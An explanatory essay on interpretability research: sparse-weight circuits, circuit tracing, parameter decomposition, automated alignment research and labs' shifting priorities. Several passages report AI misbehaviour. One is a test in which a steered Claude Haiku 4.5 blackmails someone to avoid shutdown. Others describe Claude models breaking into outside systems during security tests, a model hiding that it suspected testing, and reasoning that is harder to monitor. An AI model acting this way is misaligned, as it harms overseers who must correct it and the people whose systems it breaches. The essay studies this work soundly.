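By late 2025, Gao's team had circuits that he considered orders of magnitude simpler than the 2022 circuit. That circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 in all. The team's sparse models needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviors he considers roughly as complex. The test was also somewhat stronger, because the team averaged over all kinds of training text instead of over sentences like those in the task.

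Gao and colleagues made the models sparse by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. They then wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a fixed standard, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and their circuits smaller.

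These are real gains on a repeatable measure, but the comparison with the 2022 work is uneven because Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model, while Gao and colleagues built theirs to be easy to explain. They concede this, but guess that researchers can extend the method to existing models.

A small circuit can also be harder to isolate than it looks in its diagram. The diagram of the circuit for nested lists shows four connections, but the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and related parts that the team left out have another 1,217. The team thinks it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

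Gao and colleagues also tried a simple version of the feature test, in which they allowed each component only two values, roughly "off" and "on". Many circuits still worked, but this measure sometimes conflicted with circuit size. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits and generally made the components harder to reduce to two values. A researcher would therefore choose a different model depending on which measure they optimized.

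The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but accepts it because sparse weights guarantee that few components interact. The team has also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

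### A circuit for a meaningless task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the search method to find a circuit for a nonsensical rule, in which "when leo went to the woods" should be followed by "is", and the same phrase with "rita" should be followed by "when". A circuit of about 30 components followed this rule with over 95% accuracy, while a circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

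The model had no reason to learn the nonsensical rule, so the search had apparently produced the behavior by choosing what to remove. A commenter who works on a different method explains that, in a large network, the search can remove components that normally cancel the effects of the ones it keeps, until the remaining components happen to give the right answer.

A second experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The searches used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found only circuits that used the second name, which nearly always fails when the genders match.

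Drori replaced removed components with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori's results therefore don't show that the published circuits are wrong. Those circuits also have independent support, such as the successful prediction about long lists.

Drori had switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits at the same accuracy, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 components. Making the circuits smaller had probably made the explanations worse. Defenders of basic science warn that practical tasks reward shallow methods, and here a measure from inside the field seems to have rewarded one too.

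### Carrying the circuits over to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's feature that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and carried the change across a bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon.

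Other researchers modify the ordinary model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparser while preserving its performance. In GPT-2, the circuits found after this training overlapped with the original ones by only about 40% to 50%. The paper does not treat this as a failure, because the training is meant to reorganize the computation into a simpler form.

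A good explanation of the new model is useful if developers then use that model, but an auditor who wants to know what the original model was doing has an explanation of a different model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate the circuit for a behavior, which also raises the question of whether the explanation applies to the original model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) belongs to a different line of work, which splits up the existing weights.

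The gap between sparse and ordinary models also appears in single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, if one counts the many that are zero, but that this is not true of ordinary models.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigor to reach much larger models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the outputs of a model's MLP layers using sparse features. When they replaced those layers with it in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original model was more than 80% confident.

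To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of this correction. They draw the influences between features as an attribution graph and remove the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing a fifth of the behavior explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may still remain.

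In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt gave the N. It answered "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

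Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an outside summary, reports that the method gives satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. Satisfaction is also a weaker standard than faithfulness, since a researcher can find a wrong explanation satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly matched the graphs, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other models, still describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps.

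*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* later showed one way the graphs can mislead. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. A graph that shows a model going straight from question to answer is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate steps.

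Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time, found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. But the resulting explanation was less clean. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another worked only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which may partly explain these results.

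Transcoders may not be necessary for finding small circuits either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Splitting up the weights

Circuit tracing explains an imitation of part of the model. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each grid of weights $W$ approximately as

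$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece $c$ detects one pattern $v_c$ in the incoming activity and writes one pattern $u_c$ in response. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token.

During training, an adversary removes the supposedly unneeded pieces, fully or partly, in whatever combination does the most damage, and the model must still produce the same output. Without a rule like this, researchers could invent a separate piece for every training example and switch on only that piece when the example came up. This would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining how the model works.

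Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert between tokens and activity. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. To judge what the pieces capture, they calculated how far into training the original model was when it performed as well as the pieces do.

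| What remains in the model | Average loss | Typical probability of the right token | Share of training recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original weights | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces, with various cutoffs | 2.94 to 3.02 | 5.3% to 4.9% | 12% to 8% |

The last row looks poor, but few other studies report this measure. An earlier attempt on GPT-4 recovered 10% after replacing just one layer with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

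The adversarial results are less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. An adversary searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, and moved the predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40.2 after 320. Guessing at random among all 50,277 tokens would score at most about 10.8, so some of these combinations are essential.

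But perfect resistance may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can exploit noise in parts of the network that hardly matter on real text, as with components A and B. Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a full answer to how much resistance is enough, but they suggest asking which pieces people would realistically want to remove when studying or editing a model, and on what text.

This answer is sensible, but it weakens the claim that reverse engineering needs no outside purpose. Researchers can measure resistance to an adversary without a practical task, but they may need one to decide what counts as a good score. In a small example of a practical use, the team changed one piece by hand and altered which emoticons the model predicted.

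Scaling is still an open problem for the method, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) is a more recent attempt at it.

### What a smaller error is worth

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders raised the broader objection that nobody could say how much a smaller reconstruction error helped with safety. The unexplained part of the model might involve something as minor as punctuation or as serious as deception.

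The share of training recovered makes an error easier to interpret because it compares the explained part of a model with an earlier version of the whole model. It also revives the 2023 sceptic's worry that a seemingly accurate explanation might miss what makes a strong model stronger than a weak one. If the explained part performs like a model that has completed 10% of its training, it may leave out much of what the full model learned afterward, and the measure doesn't identify what is missing.

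Defenders can reply that an explanation with a large overall error may still be right about the behavior someone cares about. This is true of the steering experiments on Claude, but the reply supports checking the particular behavior, as the critics recommend.

#### Predicting which features steer a model

A preliminary note from Anthropic in May 2026 provides a more direct test of whether knowledge of circuits has practical value. Features that activate most strongly on similar texts can still have different effects. When a model answered a question about the color of grass, two features related to green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

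The features differed in which later features they influenced. The feature with no effect fed mainly into features for the numerical color codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature made the model answer with the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

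| Information about each feature | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the best score ranks the right feature about 1.1 places below the top on average, compared with 1.4 using only the texts and 1.5 by guessing. The improvement is modest, and because the study had only ten groups, a larger one could give a quite different result.

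The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. When the researchers steered the model toward each feature, only that one led it to blackmail.

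This is decent evidence that information about circuits can help predict a practical effect. But with three to five candidates, a researcher could try steering with each one, so researchers would have to show that the method helps when there are too many candidates to try or each trial takes a lot of time or compute. The note also did not test whether explanations that score better on faithfulness make better predictions. To test that, researchers could score several explanations of the same model by Gao's measures and see whether the highest-scoring one best predicts the effects of steering.

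### How close this comes to a frontier model

Gao can fairly argue that reverse engineering of small models has improved. In 2022 researchers worked with whole attention heads, but they now test explanations at the level of single neurons and pieces of weight matrices. Their tests are also stricter now, and they can find faults in one another's explanations without using a practical task.

It is much harder to say how fast reverse engineering is approaching frontier models. The strictest tests described here use models with at most tens of millions of parameters, often built for the purpose. Researchers have applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with much weaker standards. Each project also tends to use its own model and tasks, so an explanation with fewer parts may reflect a better method or an easier model. Testing each new method on the name task in the original GPT-2 small,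 with the same replacement values, would make progress easier to judge.

Even steady improvement on such a task might not extend to the behavior people worry about most. When Gao and colleagues announced their sparse models, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao hopes to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 and use what he learns from it to explain GPT-2. His team also acknowledges that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

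Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower project that might give an earlier answer. They would train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, but only on important cases such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers could then use the sparse circuit to predict when the frontier model would deceive someone, and check whether the predictions were right.

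## How research groups have divided their effort

Only a few groups could train a sparse model alongside a frontier model, because doing so would require access to the frontier model's internals and a great deal of computing power. How much open-ended research makes sense for a group depends on what its members know, which models they can examine and how soon they need results. Two groups can therefore accept the same arguments about curiosity-driven and task-grounded research and still divide their effort differently.

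In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team applies this reasoning to its own skills. It advises researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, that is, problems they can solve better than other people. Ordinary fine-tuning or better data can often fix a model's behavior, and many people can do that. But the team thinks it is very hard, at least in the long term, to write data realistic enough to deal with evaluation awareness. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore a good project for people used to working with a model's internals, even though its main result was an application rather than an explanation.

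### Whether reverse engineering was overcrowded

The DeepMind team said it could not easily tell whether too many people were pursuing full reverse engineering. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of AI safety research from December 2025, roughly estimates in its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on that approach. Its entry on *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200.

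If both ranges are right, reverse engineering had between 1.7 and 6.7 times as many researchers as pragmatic work. But the categories overlap. Lee Sharkey appears in both lists. The survey classifies Sam Marks's hidden-objective game as pragmatic work, but a later project of his, on AI agents that audit models, as reverse engineering.

The total number of researchers is also uncertain. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, guesses in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. The survey's two categories alone add up to between 130 and 260, so the two sources agree only if the survey's low figures are about right.

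Even an exact count would not show that reverse engineering was overcrowded. Whether it was depends on how much one more person would add there compared with elsewhere, and a hard problem may need several times as many people as an easier one. Many of the people counted may also be academics who want scientific understanding and would not move to safety work if asked. The numbers make it plausible, but do not prove, that pragmatic work was neglected at the end of 2025.

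### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities substantially over the previous year. The team had focused mainly on a long-term attempt at full reverse engineering. It now favors research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team's two main practical aims are to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes. It has also kept a program of basic science on how models think and how they generalize from training to new situations. Some of this work describes a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components.

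#### The reasons for the change

Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. People usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, which works less well if the model does more of its thinking internally. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore considers it more urgent to develop and use white-box monitoring of a model's internal activity.

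Another reason is that models have caused real incidents that need explaining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

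Anthropic found these cases by searching text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Interpretability is more useful for the next step, working out what the model believed. A model that breaks into a company's system while sincerely thinking it is in a simulation has made a mistake. It is more worrying if the model suspects the system is real and continues anyway. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove its decision. He also wants to be able to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public.

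The third pressure comes from training. The team wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, since alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Solving this practical problem may require a good deal of basic science.

#### What the decision is evidence of

Anthropic's team had worked for years on fully understanding models, with better access to frontier models than almost anyone else. Its decision to move most of its effort elsewhere is reasonable evidence that it expects near-term work to be more valuable for a group in its position. This is better evidence than the same advice from someone who had always disliked reverse engineering.

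Moving people to other work is much weaker evidence that full reverse engineering can't succeed. A greater need for monitoring and investigations would be a reason to move them even if reverse engineering were progressing as well as its supporters hoped.

The decision also reflects Anthropic's commercial interests. It sells the models that caused the incidents, so it has to explain what happened to the affected organizations and the public. Anthropic can benefit from a good investigation within weeks, while a general science of neural networks would take longer to pay off and would partly benefit its competitors. These motives are compatible with a sincere concern for safety, and outsiders have no good way to separate the two.

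The DeepMind and Anthropic decisions are also not independent judgments. Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of DeepMind all helped write a 2025 review of circuits research, which is listed in the survey entry on *Reverse engineering*. People who work together closely are likely to react to the same results and failures in similar ways.

Anthropic has moved further from full reverse engineering than from curiosity-driven research. An 18-month deadline rules out most plans to understand a whole model, but leaves plenty of time for a month or two of exploration like that behind the Assistant Axis. The team has not adopted the DeepMind procedure as a general rule, and its remaining basic science addresses broad questions.

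Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 has an example of how close this science can be to an application. The team had developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, weighting every position equally, although some contribute mostly noise.

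Kola Ayonrinde led a project to sort the model's activity into clusters and calculate a separate table for each. The new version, called the J++ lens, combines the tables using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In the team's tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. This is research into how models think, but people could also use the tool to catch unspoken reasoning.

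The change also affects the argument about which area the next researcher should join, because by the critics' own reasoning, each researcher who leaves reverse engineering strengthens the case for the next one to join it. The midpoints of the Shallow Review's estimates are 150 people working on reverse engineering and 45 on pragmatic work. If a hypothetical 40 people then moved from the first group to the second, there would be 110 and 85, and reverse engineering would have 1.3 times as many people instead of 3.3 times.

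### Groups that kept longer-term work

Potts, who teaches at Stanford, thinks that even people who would rather wait before investing in deeper theories should hope someone else is working on them. He compares doing without scientific theories of AI to doing structural engineering without models of wind. This is a good argument for having some people do the work, but it leaves open how many people should do it and who.

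Universities are an obvious place for curiosity-driven research. Most academics can't study a frontier company's private models or training data, but they also don't have to explain recent incidents. The Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup November 2026* (2026), from Harvard, includes four new papers on interpretability and the theory of AI. One studies how to detect rule violations in OthelloGPT, a small model that plays the board game Othello, and traces how the probability the model gives to an illegal move changes during a game. Another analyzes theoretically how training on written reasoning teaches models to reason.

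The DeepMind procedure would exclude a toy model like OthelloGPT by default. Studying one makes more sense for a university, since the rules of Othello are known exactly, the model takes little compute to run, and anyone can check the result.

The Alignment Research Center, which continued its theoretical work through 2026, needs even less access because it can test its ideas on tiny or untrained networks. It has no product to release, so if a method fails on a 16-neuron network, the center loses time, but no customers are left with an unmonitored model.

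OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is harder to explain by access or deadlines, because the company faces similar pressures to Anthropic. Leo Gao's team spent 2025 working on models far too small to sell. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", though he adds that a healthy field also needs good feedback from experiments. A large company can evidently support such work if some of its researchers believe in it, so Anthropic's pressures did not make its decision inevitable.

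OpenAI remained interested in basic questions about networks in 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who argues that most neurons already have one main job.

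Goodfire has a commercial reason to pursue long-term research. In his 2025 essay, Ho hopes that a science of neural networks will let developers debug models and design them deliberately. He mentions OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT, which had felt off to expert testers before its release. He thinks that with better tools, they might have traced that impression to a specific change in the model.

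Goodfire also studies models of biology. It found that the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, shows where a species belongs on the tree of life. Researchers can check such a finding against what biologists already know, an advantage they lack when studying chatbots. They might also learn new biology from the model, which would make the work worthwhile even if it did nothing for chatbot safety. Ho accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behavior people will ever be able to explain. If OpenAI does acquire the company, Goodfire's researchers could get access to frontier models but lose some of their freedom from deadlines.

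### Training an assistant to explain models

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both the DeepMind team and Gao, proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. This gives groups an alternative to seeking a human-readable account of a whole network or building simple tools for particular problems. The paper agrees with critics that research should be tied to observable behavior, and with defenders that much of what networks do is built up from smaller parts. But it raises the concern that pragmatic work pays too little attention to those parts and that full reverse engineering is indirect and possibly hopeless.

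Researchers would start with a task that an assistant could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internal structure. For example, it might have to predict the effect of changing the network's activity, or find the neurons that turn a behavior on or off. They would train the assistant on a very large number of such problems, in a way that lets people extract what it has learned.

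Predictive Concept Decoders are the main example. An encoder compresses the internal activity of the model under study into a short list of active concepts. A separate decoder, which sees only this list, must predict what the model will do. The system is first trained on many pairs of internal activity and output taken from ordinary web text, and the decoder is then trained further to answer a user's questions.

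The decoder's only information about the internal activity is the encoder's short list of concepts, so a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. Future assistants might replace the list with logical formulas, which could also show how the concepts combine. Researchers could also reward an assistant for how well people, or language models standing in for them, perform when using its answers.

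This approach gives researchers a measure of progress and a way to use more computing power, both of which hand-drawn circuits lack. But it assumes that only an assistant that understands the network can do well at the task. Predicting a model's next words is a doubtful test of understanding, because an assistant could do fairly well by recovering the text the model has just read and guessing how it continues. Some activation oracles seem to have had this problem. Predicting the effects of changes inside the network is a better test, since the text is the same before and after the change.

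The proposal also shifts the task of understanding the model from people to a second network, the assistant. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says that the assistant has an incentive to understand the model completely, and presumably would if it were large enough and had enough data. Even if that happened, people would see only a short list of concepts and some answers. They would have to trust the assistant's account of the model, much as they would have to trust the algorithm in the Alignment Research Center's plan.

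Assistants of this kind have already been useful in audits. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained at Anthropic revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Transluce, the nonprofit that developed Predictive Concept Decoders, is now training Oversight Foundation Models, which are meant to answer questions about other models' behavior better than people can. One of its November 2026 reports covers predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Transluce has also been investigating incidents in which AI agents targeted American and Canadian government websites, so it too divides its time between long-term tools and urgent problems.

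### What automated research changes

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, although they are much better at some parts than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in other models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the model's scores on several safety benchmarks to look for improvements.

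The best methods substantially reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers asked 28 experienced people to develop methods for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

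Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) covers research on training, not interpretability. Chen and colleagues chose the problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they note that measuring the success of alignment research in general is enormously challenging. The study shows that agents can improve a score in ways that generalize once someone has decided what to score.

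Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score within about 5 percentage points of 50%, so even the best model was not clearly much better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

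In a hypothetical project, researchers spend 2 weeks deciding what to test and 8 weeks running the experiments. If agents run the experiments ten times faster, the project takes $2 + 8/10 = 2.8$ weeks, and the share of time spent deciding what to test rises from 20% to 71%.

Defenders of curiosity can conclude that people should leave measurable work to agents and look for new concepts and questions themselves. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a related argument. He expects agents to automate experiments fairly soon, because this takes nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. He considers theoretical work harder to automate because it has no clear measure of progress. He puts benchmark design in the same category, and thinks that specifying what experiments should measure matters more when they are easy to run.

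Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Eight weeks of experiments would now accomplish what used to take 80, so a good test is far more valuable than before. Critics could argue that researchers should turn as many safety problems as they can into tasks with trustworthy scores and let agents work on them. Researchers might also postpone basic science that agents could do much faster in a few years, though that is risky because it depends on how quickly the agents' judgment improves.

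Both conclusions leave people to decide what to measure, but they differ on how to do it well. Cotton-Barratt's argument supports thinking carefully about goals and measures more than it supports following whatever looks interesting. Studying a puzzling model closely might produce a better measure, but so might starting from a specific danger and asking what would show that it had gone away.

Automation may help full reverse engineering more than it helps curiosity-driven science, because reverse engineering already has scores that agents could try to improve. An agent could search continuously for smaller circuits, or try thousands of ways to estimate a network's accuracy. Goodfire was already using agents for interpretability research in 2025 and reported promising results. But a circuit for a meaningless rule scored well on the usual measure of a small circuit's quality, and agents would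 probably find many more like it because they can try far more circuits than a person could.
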